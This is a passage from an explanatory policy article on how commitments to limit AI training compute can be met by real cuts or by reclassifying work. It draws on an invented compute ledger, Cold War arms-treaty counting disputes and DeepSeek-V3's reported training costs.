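# What counts as a reduction in commitments to limit AI compute or AI capabilities

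## What a commitment can count, and how a cut can exist only on paper

A commitment to limit artificial intelligence (AI) is a promise by a company or a state to keep some part of AI development below a stated level. Such promises appear in laws, draft treaties and company announcements. Many of them are measured in compute, or computing power, because developers make modern AI models by running very large numbers of arithmetic steps on specialised chips. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step. The speed of a machine is measured in FLOP/s, the number of steps it can run per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for an international pause mechanism, uses FLOP to describe a training run and FLOP/s to describe the machines that could carry one out.

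In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for steering the pace of automated AI development, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They asked for the means to slow down if that became necessary, not for a pause. Any such tool needs a counting rule, the part of a commitment that sets which items count, in what unit, and when. A developer can lower the counted figure by doing less, or by reclassification, which means carrying on as before but moving some of the work into a category the rule leaves out.

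### Where a developer spends compute

Work on a new model begins well before the training run that produces it. Researchers train trial models of various sizes to find out which ideas work, and some of these models are never released. They use existing models to generate training material, known as synthetic data. They may also train one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher, in a process known as distillation. Pretraining comes next and is usually the largest stage of training. In it, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Post-training is all later training of the pretrained model. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Inference means running a trained model, either for customers or inside the company.

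Pretraining compute has a simple estimate:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (short pieces of text). The six comes from the operations performed per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to calculate how the parameter should change. A model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and half the tokens would need half the compute. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N includes only those.

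The rule is crude but it works. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research centre, checked it on Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B. The rule gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6 per cent. The study also describes a hardware-based method, which multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run, and the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieved, typically 20 to 60 per cent.

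Neither figure is much help in estimating what a developer spends on the way to a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final training runs, including pretraining and post-training, with all spending on compute for research and development. Final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Z.ai and MiniMax are smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their totals in stock-market filings. These percentages are shares of money, and the final run's share of actual FLOP is probably somewhat higher because chips sit idle more often during experiments. The OpenAI figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI, the research group that published both analyses, estimated the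 company's total of about $5 billion from press reports that relied partly on projections, and had to guess over how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs.

The line between training and inference is also blurred. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model to see what it does. Erben and colleagues give an extreme case in AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. A rule that exempted inference without specifying which inference would have missed more than 99 per cent of the compute behind that program.

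### Four quantities and four kinds of promise

Training compute, meaning the total FLOP spent on training a model, is the most familiar quantity to limit, though people still dispute which activities belong in the total. A commitment can also limit hardware. Because chips differ, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated performance. Another option is to limit how much compute goes to research, to training or to customers. A commitment can also limit capability directly, as measured by benchmarks, tests for dangerous abilities or the model's error in predicting text. Mint's *Explained* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit based partly on prediction error in November 2026.

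For each quantity, small differences in wording change what a commitment limits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of enforcement measures in proposed AI agreements, note that a compute threshold can refer to total FLOP or to FLOP/s. If only speed is limited, a cluster held to half speed can reach the same total by running twice as long, and if only the total for each run is limited, a developer can do more runs. For hardware, it matters whether a commitment covers the chips a developer owns or the chips it uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, yet the company owned very little of that hardware and rented the rest from cloud providers. A commitment covering only the chips it owned would have applied to very little of the hardware it used.

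The promises themselves come in four kinds.

- A cap names a figure that a run, a company or a country may not exceed. A cap above present use costs nothing today.
- A reduction promises less than a baseline, which may be last year's figure or a planned path of growth.
- A pause stops a named activity until a date or a condition. When OpenAI halted training and testing of its most advanced models in September 2026, it gave a condition only: according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*, it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards and alignment improvements in place.
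- A limit on a share fixes a proportion, for instance the part of all compute that may go to research.

A company can keep a commitment to reduce the share of its compute used for research while increasing the amount, if its total compute grows fast enough. Epoch AI estimates that research and development took about $5 billion of OpenAI's $6.8 billion in compute spending in 2024, or 74 per cent, and roughly half of its compute in 2025. Over the same year, OpenAI's capacity grew from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If the shares of spending carry over to chips, compute for research roughly tripled while its share fell by about a third. OpenAI had made no promise about that share, but if it had promised a reduction, it could have reported success.

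### Why compute stands in for capability

Most people who want to limit compute are worried about what the resulting models can do, and they use compute as a stand-in because it is much easier to measure and control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make this case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. People can easily copy data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical objects that a supplier can refuse to sell. Large clusters of chips fill data centres and draw a lot of power, which makes them detectable. Operations are easy to count, and a handful of firms control the key steps of chip production. Developers can also estimate the compute of a run before it starts, when there is no model yet to test.

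Training compute correlates with capability. Erben and colleagues point to a comparison of 231 language models in which larger training runs went with lower log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. Compute also gives some guide to average performance across many tasks, but it predicts performance on any single task poorly. A FLOP count is therefore of little use in a commitment about one ability, such as helping with a cyberattack.

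As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so a state that kept every training run under the same compute limit for five years would still end up with more capable models. Analysts correct for this with effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms so that equal values mean roughly equal capability. The adjustment is an estimate, however, and Erben and colleagues warn that measuring efficiency at the largest scales is prohibitively expensive. The effect of better algorithms may be large at present. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who attributes a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to efficiency gains rather than absolute compute.

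A limit on compute can also miss gains from post-training, which can improve a model substantially with little compute. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, a model with 1.3 billion parameters rose from 45 to 68 per cent on GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning, after fine-tuning on synthetic data that took about 2 per cent of its original training compute. They caution that small models improved in this way seem to lack the flexibility of larger ones across subjects, and that substantial pretraining still seems necessary for such gains. They call compute the best proxy available before deployment, which seems fair on their evidence, but this is a weaker claim than that less compute means less capability. Epoch AI observed that GPT-5 had already departed from OpenAI's pattern of increasing training compute about a hundredfold with each generation.

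Capability can also come from inference. A model that writes out long chains of reasoning, or tries a problem many times and keeps the best attempt, does better with no further training. In a hypothetical example in *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) describes a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10^24 in a model that uses heavy inference. The training-compute regimes that Ansari reviews, in Europe, the United States and Britain, all attach their obligations only to training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests adding the logarithm of training compute to the logarithm of inference compute, with a weight on each, though somebody must choose the weights. On such a scale, a developer that cut its training compute tenfold and raised its inference compute enough would show no reduction.

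Researchers disagree about how much all this should count against compute limits. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds three camps in the literature: some authors favour compute thresholds if regulators execute them well, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others accept them only alongside closer measures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the best-known critic, the researcher Sara Hooker, as calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which sorts models into tiers of access, takes a middle course. It ranks training compute below benchmarks and tests for dangerous capabilities, as the easiest to measure but coarsest of the three indicators. It treats high compute as a reason to consider a model capable but not low compute as proof that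 it is weak, so compute can set a floor but never a ceiling. A cap on training compute assumes that low compute does keep a model weak, so it needs more support than a reporting threshold does.

### An invented ledger

Suppose a developer announces that it has halved the pretraining compute for its new flagship model. The invented figures below give the developer's compute over two years in units of 10^26 FLOP. Each unit is about 1,700 times the compute of the small pretraining run worked out earlier.

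| Compute (10^26 FLOP) | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3 | 1.5 | −50% |
| Post-training | 1 | 2.5 | +150% |
| Teacher models and synthetic data | 1 | 2.5 | +150% |
| Experiments | 3 | 4 | +33% |
| Inference for customers | 2 | 3.5 | +75% |
| *Final model's own training (pretraining and post-training)* | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| *The same, with teacher models and data* | 5 | 6.5 | +30% |
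| *All development* | 8 | 10.5 | +31% |
| *Total use* | 10 | 14 | +40% |

As announced, pretraining compute fell by 50 per cent, but the developer moved that compute into post-training, so the final model was itself trained with as much compute as its predecessor. The developer also used more compute on a teacher model and synthetic data. Training compute rose by 30 per cent with those included, and total development compute rose by 31 per cent once experiments were added. The company's total compute use, including serving customers, rose by 40 per cent from the year before.

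Other promises would have worked no better. Development compute rose from 8 of 10 units in the first year to 10.5 of 14 in the second, but its share fell from 80 to 75 per cent, so a pledge to shift compute from research towards customers would also have been kept. A hardware cap could also have required no cut. An H100 has a peak speed near 10^15 FLOP/s; at 40 per cent of that it performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. At that rate, the compute in the ledger would require some 79,000 chips in year one and 111,000 in year two, so a cap of 120,000 would have been met in both years.

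The table also doesn't show whether the new model is weaker than the old one. It could well be stronger, since it had half the pretraining but two and a half times as much post-training and teacher data. The invented company put half of its year-one development compute into the final model, whereas Denain and Wu found that real developers put in a tenth to a quarter of their spending. A real developer would therefore have more uncounted activity to move work into.

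### Five questions for every case

The ledger leads to five questions about any commitment: what does it count, in what unit, against what baseline, with what exemptions, and who checks?

Experts disagree about which computation to count. Erben and colleagues would include computation that directly updates the final model's parameters and computation that produces training signals specific to that model. They leave out discarded experiments, which they treat as contributions to general knowledge, and synthetic data that other models could reuse, though they acknowledge that the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that enhance a model. For a frozen teacher, they would count the computation used to run it but not to train it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want to count everything upstream of the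 final system, including the training of teachers and the abandoned branches, because a developer with a reason to report less will exploit whatever the rule omits. If the synthetic data in the ledger is reusable and most of the teacher's computation went into training it, the total stays at about 4 units under the narrower rule but rises from 8 to 10.5 under the wider one. The narrower rule is meant to pick out the most advanced models for scrutiny, and a rough, stable number is enough for that. A promised reduction needs a stricter count, because the promise gives the developer a motive to shift work into categories the rule leaves out.

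The unit of account is the thing to which the limit applies: a run, a model, a developer, a chip or a country. Suppose the developer in the ledger splits its 2.5 units of year-two post-training equally among five variants, which share one pretrained base but differ in their fine-tuning, and calls each a model. Each then has 1.5 units of pretraining and 0.5 of post-training, for a total of 2, half the figure for the single model of year one. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or whole families of models for this sort of reason, and their definition of a developer includes several legal entities in formal partnership. Otherwise one company could pretrain a model and its partner could finish it, each staying under the limit.

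A generous baseline can make an increase look like a cut. If the same company had planned to double its total use to 20 units, its 14 units would be 30 per cent below plan but 40 per cent above the year before. Switching measurement methods can also produce a cut on paper. Erben and colleagues found that the parameter method and the hardware method differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. A developer that used the method with the higher result for its baseline and the other one afterwards could report a cut of 29 per cent without reducing its use. The researchers propose reporting both results and taking the geometric mean, and they would not require developers to track in detail minor activities that together use less than 20 per cent of training compute. Errors of this size hardly matter to a threshold that distinguishes 10^25 from 10^26 FLOP, but they would obscure whether a developer had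 made a promised cut of a fifth.

Exemptions are usually well meant. Casper and colleagues would leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers are not penalised for caution. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety techniques often improve capability too, and the two are hard to separate. In the ledger, labelling 1 of the 2.5 units of post-training as safety work would lower the final model's count from 4 to 3, so an unchanged total would be reported as a 25 per cent fall. Casper and colleagues recognise this danger and ask for an auditable justification for each exemption. They would also exempt free, openly available resources, but suggest that regulators may wish to count anything the developer itself released within, say, the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish its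 half-finished base model and then build on it without counting the compute used to train it.

Outsiders can most easily verify the figures least relevant to the promise. Cloud providers and chip records can support an estimate of total use, here the rise from 10 to 14. Hardware measurements cannot show which technique used which FLOP, so the division into pretraining, post-training and experiments has to come from the developer's own records, and the parameter method relies on model and data sizes that companies keep secret. Casper and colleagues propose itemised reports that an auditor can inspect activity by activity, which helps with declared work. Koopmanschap and Barten find that undeclared work is harder to detect in smaller facilities, because satellites reliably identify sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. At 40 per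 cent of peak speed, a 10-megawatt site could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, which is most of the pretraining in year two of the ledger.

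## Arms treaties: relabelled divisions, converted launchers and stored warheads

Governments negotiating arms treaties faced the problems in the invented ledger long before anyone proposed limiting compute. They had to settle which weapons counted, where, from what date, and how a weapon could be removed from the count. Two of these treaties led to open disputes over whether a signatory had reduced its weapons or only relabelled them.

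### Tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals

On 19 November 1990 the sixteen members of NATO and the six members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)*. It limited five kinds of weapon, and only between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each alliance could keep 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters in that area, and had 40 months after the treaty entered into force to reach those limits. Smaller zones within the area had lower limits on ground weapons, so that neither side could mass its forces in one place.

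The counting rule was strict on paper. The American commentary *Article III* explains that every weapon of the five kinds inside the area counted unless it fell under one of seven exceptions. These included weapons still being manufactured, weapons used only for research, museum pieces, and some armoured vehicles and helicopters of internal security forces. A state's use of an exception also had to match its normal practice before signature. As an example of a mismatch, the commentary describes a state that had kept about 50 tanks for research for years and then declared 500. An alliance could have at most 16,500 of its 20,000 tanks in active units and had to keep the rest in designated storage sites, where they still counted towards the total.

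None of this applied east of the Urals, and the Soviet army moved a great deal of equipment there during the talks. The Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) lists 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured vehicles and 25,000 pieces of artillery moved between January 1989 and November 1990, or 57,300 items in all. About 20,800 went to units in the eastern Soviet Union and 29,500 into storage, while the army kept another 7,000 guns for replacement and repair. *Reduction Years*, a history of how the parties carried out their cuts, reports that the treaty originally obliged the Soviet Union to eliminate about 18,200 ground weapons, which is about a third of the number moved.

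*The CFE Treaty*, a report by a US congressional committee, attributes the move partly to Moscow's unilateral cuts, partly to agreements to withdraw from Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany, and partly to the Soviet defence establishment's wish to escape the treaty's destruction requirements. US officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1990) said that the transfers had left only about half as many weapons to destroy as once projected. Even so, the move broke no rule. A British minister told Parliament in March 1991 that the stockpile was "not illegal under the treaty" but a cause for concern, because it lay just outside the area the treaty covered (Hansard, 1991). The treaty aimed to remove the capability for a surprise attack in Europe, and a tank in Siberia is less useful for that than a tank in Ukraine. By that measure the move was a real reduction, although the Soviet army still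 had the tanks and could have brought them back.

### Three divisions under a new name

The Soviet Union's actions inside the area were harder to defend. When the signatories exchanged data in November 1990, the Soviet Union left out more than 6,000 weapons belonging to naval infantry, coastal defence, the Strategic Rocket Forces (which operate land-based nuclear missiles), civil defence and several other bodies. In corrected data the following February, it accepted that some of them counted but still excluded almost 5,500, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an American account of the dispute. Many of these had recently belonged to the regular army. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Moscow had transferred three army divisions, with their weapons, to naval infantry, coastal defence and rocket units.

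The Soviet Union argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces. The argument had some basis, since the United States had itself insisted on keeping navies out of the talks. One American official told the newspaper that the Soviet General Staff wanted to remind Washington of this and to have navies covered as well. Pentagon officials mostly saw the Soviet position as "plain old chiseling". The Soviet Union relied on the exception for internal security to exclude the armoured vehicles of its rocket forces.

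The other 21 signatories rejected the naval claim, and the treaty's text supported them. The rule counted weapons by type and location, regardless of which organisation held them, and naval infantry were not among the exceptions. When the negotiators wanted to exempt land-based naval aircraft, they wrote a separate declaration. The American commentary therefore put the burden of proof on the state claiming an exemption. The quantities also mattered, since the disputed naval and coastal units had 933 tanks, about 7 per cent of the 13,150 that the Soviet Union could keep in the area.

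The United States refused to send the treaty to the Senate for ratification until Moscow gave way. In the spring, the Soviets offered to count half of the disputed weapons (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Offer U.S. ‘Half a Loaf’ on European Arms Treaty*), but the offer did not settle the dispute.

### The settlement of June 1991

The parties settled the dispute in Vienna on 14 June 1991, though neither side formally gave up its reading of the treaty. The Soviet government's *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) set out legally binding obligations, which the other signatories accepted in statements of their own. A separate Soviet political pledge covered the equipment east of the Urals. The two Soviet documents gave the following quantities.

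| | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved east of the Urals before signature | 16,400 | 15,900 | 25,000 | 57,300 |
| Held by coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 | 2,631 |
| Held by naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | 1,107 |
| Held by the Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | 1,701 |
| Extra cuts to offset the naval and coastal units | 933 | 1,725 | 1,080 | 3,738 |
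| Pledged destruction or conversion east of the Urals | 6,000 | 1,500 | 7,000 | 14,500 |

The coastal and naval units kept their weapons, but the Soviet Union had to cut the same number elsewhere to keep its total within the treaty's ceilings. It also agreed to keep those units no larger than they were on the day of signature, and to open them to inspection at the request of other parties. The rocket forces' 1,701 vehicles still did not count toward the ceilings. In return, the Soviet Union accepted that number as a cap and promised not to give those forces any other ground weapons of the types the treaty limited, so that it could not move weapons there to avoid the limits.

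The most important clause for the future said that all weapons of the kinds the treaty limited, if based on land in the area, would count "irrespective of assignment" unless the treaty or its associated documents said otherwise, so a country could no longer change its count by transferring a tank to another service.

The offsetting cuts required less destruction than the table suggests. The army had to eliminate only half of the tanks and guns inside the area, with half of the 933 tanks rounded up to 467. It could withdraw the rest and eliminate an equal number beyond the Urals. It also did not have to eliminate all 1,725 armoured vehicles. It could modify 753 troop carriers by removing the seats on one side and welding in ammunition racks, which turned them into a type that the treaty did not count. *Reduction Years* gives the armoured-vehicle figure as 972, apparently leaving out these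 753. The settlement about relabelling thus allowed some vehicles to be relabelled, although the conversion followed a published procedure and did reduce the number of soldiers that a vehicle could carry.

The pledge for the east covered about a quarter of the 57,000 weapons moved there, and the Soviet army could choose which weapons to give up from everything it had beyond the Urals, including old machines. Western states could check this only by satellite. Moscow also promised not to store the equipment in sets ready for whole military units, which would have made a quick return easier. Russia carried out the pledge, and NATO governments confirmed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks*. By the same article's assessment, Moscow would have had to destroy most of the weapons if it hadn't moved them, so the move largely worked as a way to save equipment.

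Then the Soviet Union, the party that owed the cuts, broke up. Eight new states inherited its obligations and divided its weapons among themselves at Tashkent in May 1992. The cuts they declared they owed that December fell short of the original Soviet obligation by 1,789 tanks and 819 armoured vehicles. Some governments did not know what they owned. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which were at war, reported more weapons than their ceilings allowed but no obligation to reduce them. Two years later the shortfall had narrowed to 539 tanks but grown to 1,394 armoured vehicles. An AI commitment that binds a company by name would need a rule for breakups, since companies split and sell parts of themselves far more often than states do.

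### Three ways to count a warhead

Nuclear warheads are harder to count than tanks because they sit under missile nose cones, hidden from satellites. Washington and Moscow tried three counting methods in turn.

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. Every Trident II, an American submarine missile, counted as eight warheads and every Minuteman III, an American land-based missile, as three, however many it carried. Each side could therefore work out the other's total from the number of missiles, and inspectors only had to check that a missile carried no more than its assigned number. The method tends to overcount. In March 2021, according to an estimate in the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*, 200 deployed Trident II missiles carried 909 warheads,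 but under START I's rule they would have counted as 1,600. Taking warheads off missiles and storing them didn't lower a country's count, unless the country used a limited procedure for reducing the number assigned to a missile type.

START I left a gap for spare missiles. Its numerical limits did not apply to missiles outside their launchers, except those intended for mobile launchers, according to *Article-by-Article Analysis*, a commentary on the treaty's elimination rules. The treaty's other provisions still applied to a spare missile until its owner had made it inoperable.

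The Moscow Treaty of 2002 barely specified how to count warheads. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 strategic warheads by the end of 2012, and referred to statements by the two presidents for what that meant. President Bush had spoken of "operationally deployed" warheads, and the United States counted on that basis, which excluded warheads in long-term storage. A crew could therefore remove a warhead from the count by moving it from a missile to a bunker, and could put it back later. The treaty required neither side to destroy anything and had no inspections of its own. New START replaced it in February 2011, before the deadline.

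New START, which the two presidents signed in 2010 as a *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, had three limits:

- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed missiles and bombers
- 800 launchers and bombers in total, whether deployed or not

New START counted the warheads actually on board missiles, and inspectors could visit a base to check. It counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, although a B-52H can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Bombers normally stood unloaded in peacetime, so a count of the weapons on board would have been zero. The 1,357 warheads that the United States declared in March 2021 included 50 attributed to bombers in this way, which the Federation of American Scientists called "fake". Stored warheads again stayed outside the limit. The Federation estimated that the number of warheads deployed on American submarines had fallen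 by 100 in six months, but the treaty did not require the United States to dismantle any of the warheads it removed.

Limits on AI chips involve the same choice of counting method. A rule modelled on START I would count every chip at its rated speed, whether or not it was in use, while one modelled on the Moscow Treaty would count only chips in use and exclude those in storage.

### Converted launchers and renamed silos

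The parties had to meet New START's limits by 5 February 2018, and both announced that they had. According to Arms Control Association figures, Russia had 779 launchers and bombers and the United States had 800, the maximum allowed.

Russia's foreign ministry objected to the American total in a statement quoted in TASS's *Russia urges US to ensure that contested points on New START Treaty* (2018). It said that the United States had excluded 56 Trident II launchers and 41 B-52H bombers after converting them in ways that Russia could not confirm, and had renamed four "silo training launchers" as "training silos", a category that the treaty does not contain. Counting all 101 items would have raised the American total to 901.

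The treaty's protocol let an owner remove a launcher or bomber from the count by converting it so that it could no longer use the missiles or nuclear weapons in question. The other side had to be able to confirm the result, and the owner had to give a demonstration if the result was ambiguous. For submarine launchers, the owner could use any of several listed procedures, such as shrinking the tube until even the owner's smallest submarine missile would not fit, or removing equipment needed for a launch.

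In *New START controversies* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2018), the analyst Pavel Podvig reconstructed what the Americans had done. The navy had taken four tubes out of use on each of 14 submarines by removing the gas generators that eject the missile and bolting the covers shut. It could reverse these changes. By Podvig's account, the United States replied that the treaty did not require irreversible conversions, and that Russia could inspect the tubes for as long as the treaty was in force.

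Podvig at first thought that Russia probably had a point. He argued that if a navy can refit a tube, the tube is an empty launcher and should count toward the limit of 800. After a reader pointed him to the list of procedures, he conceded that the case was weaker than he had thought, but he did not drop it entirely. The right to confirm a conversion was vague, since the treaty did not specify what should happen if a demonstration failed to convince the other side. He worried less about the bombers. No bomber conversion is fully irreversible, but other evidence can show what an aircraft is for. New START also required nuclear bombers to look different from non-nuclear ones of the same type, and in general kept the two at separate bases.

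The wording was loose because the negotiators of New START wanted simpler procedures than those of START I, which had required thorough destruction. To eliminate a mobile missile's launch canister under START I, for example, a crew had to cut it into pieces in a prescribed way while inspectors watched and then signed a report. Russia had complained about the cost of such work, according to Podvig. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes the new treaty's monitoring regime as less costly and complex than that of START. The parties saved money on conversions, but they later argued about whether the conversions were real.

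Podvig largely sided with the United States on the silos. The treaty defined a silo training launcher as a "full-scale" launcher used for training, and the United States argued that a replica unable to launch a missile is not full-scale. However, it had reported the same silos as silo training launchers under the old START treaty. The label also mattered for a separate limit. New START allowed a base only one silo training launcher for each type of missile there, and two of the four silos were at F.E. Warren Air Force Base, which by then had a single type, so counting both would have exceeded the limit. The four replicas made no difference to the nuclear balance, but this is the clearest case of reclassification among the three complaints because only the name of the silos changed.

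The two governments never settled the dispute. Russia had objected to the conversions before its statement of February 2018. By Podvig's account, the two sides considered a joint declaration in 2017 that they agreed to disagree, but never issued one. In February 2019, MPR News' *Russian official* (2019) reported that a Russian deputy foreign minister was still raising the 56 launchers. The parties nonetheless extended the treaty for five years in February 2021. Russia suspended it in February 2023. According to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), Russia stopped sending data and notifications on 28 February 2023, including those about converted weapons, but said it would keep to the central limits.

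New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia said in its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) that it had proposed keeping the ceilings for at least another year, had received no formal answer, and now considered both sides free of their obligations. The United States had relied on the treaty's inspections to defend its conversions. No treaty now gives Russia the right to inspect the bolted tubes or stops the United States from reopening them.

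### Which remedies worked, and how far they carry over to software

Closed definitions have the best record. The words "irrespective of assignment" removed the reason to rename a division, because the count no longer depended on who held the tank. An AI agreement could copy this almost directly by counting all training compute unless the text names an exception, whichever team, subsidiary or contractor uses it and whatever the developer calls the work. The test of normal practice also applies to AI. A company that had used a twentieth of its compute for exempt safety research and then declared half of it exempt would have to explain the increase.

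Lists of types are harder to apply to AI. New START named every existing type of missile and bomber and specified when a new weapon began to count. A missile counted once it left the factory, and a submarine's launchers counted once the shipyard launched the submarine. A similar rule could work for chips, since they also leave factories. But a developer can fine-tune a new model variant in hours without doing anything an outsider could observe, so a list of named models would soon be out of date.

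A dated inventory stopped the coastal defence forces from growing, because it capped their weapons at the number they had on 19 November 1990. That date was too late to capture the equipment already moved beyond the Urals. Soviet figures put 41,580 tanks in the treaty area in July 1988 and 20,694 at signature. Reducing to 13,150 was a cut of 68 per cent from the earlier figure but only 36 per cent from the later one. A baseline from before the talks would have shown how much of the cut came from relocation.

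An inventory proves less for software than for tanks. Inspectors who find a trained model on one server cannot rule out copies elsewhere, whereas a tank in one depot cannot also be in another. Location also matters less, because a company can use a data centre abroad immediately over a network, while an army needs trains and time to bring tanks back from Siberia, and satellites may see the move. A limit that applied only within certain borders would therefore leave a larger gap than the line at the Urals did.

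Elimination procedures worked when they did lasting physical damage in front of witnesses. New START's procedures for the Trident tubes fell short because one of the permitted options was reversible. Letting the owner choose from a list did no harm, since the CFE Treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* also accepted any one of its listed procedures. Adding safeguards to an AI model, or training it to refuse certain tasks, is much like bolting a tube's cover shut, because the developer can undo the change or go back to an earlier copy. Deleting a model is final only for the copy deleted. A commitment that needs irreversible steps would have to apply them to hardware, because a crew can destroy a chip just as it can cut up a canister.

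Dispute forums have a mixed record. Both treaties had a standing commission where the parties could raise complaints. The CFE dispute ended within seven months, but largely because of direct talks between Washington and Moscow and pressure from the United States' refusal to ratify the treaty. New START was already in force when Russia complained about the launchers, and its commission could not impose an answer.

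Forums of this kind are also slow. Under the CFE Treaty, a state that claimed unusually many exemptions had to explain them only after doing so in three annual reports in a row. An AI developer could finish several models in that time, and it can move its chips from one kind of work to another in a day. An AI agreement would need much more frequent reports and a rule for the period before a dispute is settled. That rule could follow the American reading of the CFE Treaty, under which a disputed item counts until its owner has proved that an exception covers it.

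## Two models with small training figures: DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Both models had low training figures, but not because of any treaty or pledge. DeepSeek's figure was low partly because the company left some things out of it. OpenAI's fell because the company had found a way to improve its models with less compute. These cases show how a training figure can shrink in the ordinary course of business, before anyone has a motive to manipulate it.

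### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model's training compute in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). The chips were H800s, which match the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 but have slower memory and connections. DeepSeek assumed that renting an H800 costs $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
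| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek recorded the GPU hours itself, but the dollar cost depends on the assumed rental price. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu use in their estimates, the same training would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. A developer that promised to spend less on training could therefore keep its promise without using less compute, by waiting for rental prices to fall.

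The FLOP count follows from the formula for pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times 37 \times 10^{9} \times 14.8 \times 10^{12} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

The published GPU-hours are consistent with this result. Spread over 2.664 million GPU-hours, the total comes to about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip. That is 35 per cent of the H800's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, or 23 per cent of its peak for the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used in much of the training. Both rates are normal. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, 18 times as much, so a counting rule has to specify which parameters to count.

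DeepSeek disclosed some of the costs that its total leaves out. The total covers only the "official training" of the model and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change one component at a time to see how much it matters. If the final run took the same share of research and development spending as at the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, the full cost would have been between $25 million and $58 million. This is only a guess by analogy, since DeepSeek may have worked quite differently from those companies.

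### The models that taught DeepSeek-V3

Post-training noticeably improved the model's reasoning but took only 5,000 GPU-hours, less than 0.2 per cent of the total. DeepSeek could keep it so short because other models generated much of the training data. For problems in mathematics, programming and logic, an internal model from the company's R1 series generated answers that were accurate but often too long and badly formatted. DeepSeek therefore trained a separate expert model for each subject on a mixture of R1's answers and the original ones, had the experts generate new answers, and kept the best for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3. For creative writing and simple questions, an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, generated the answers and people checked them.

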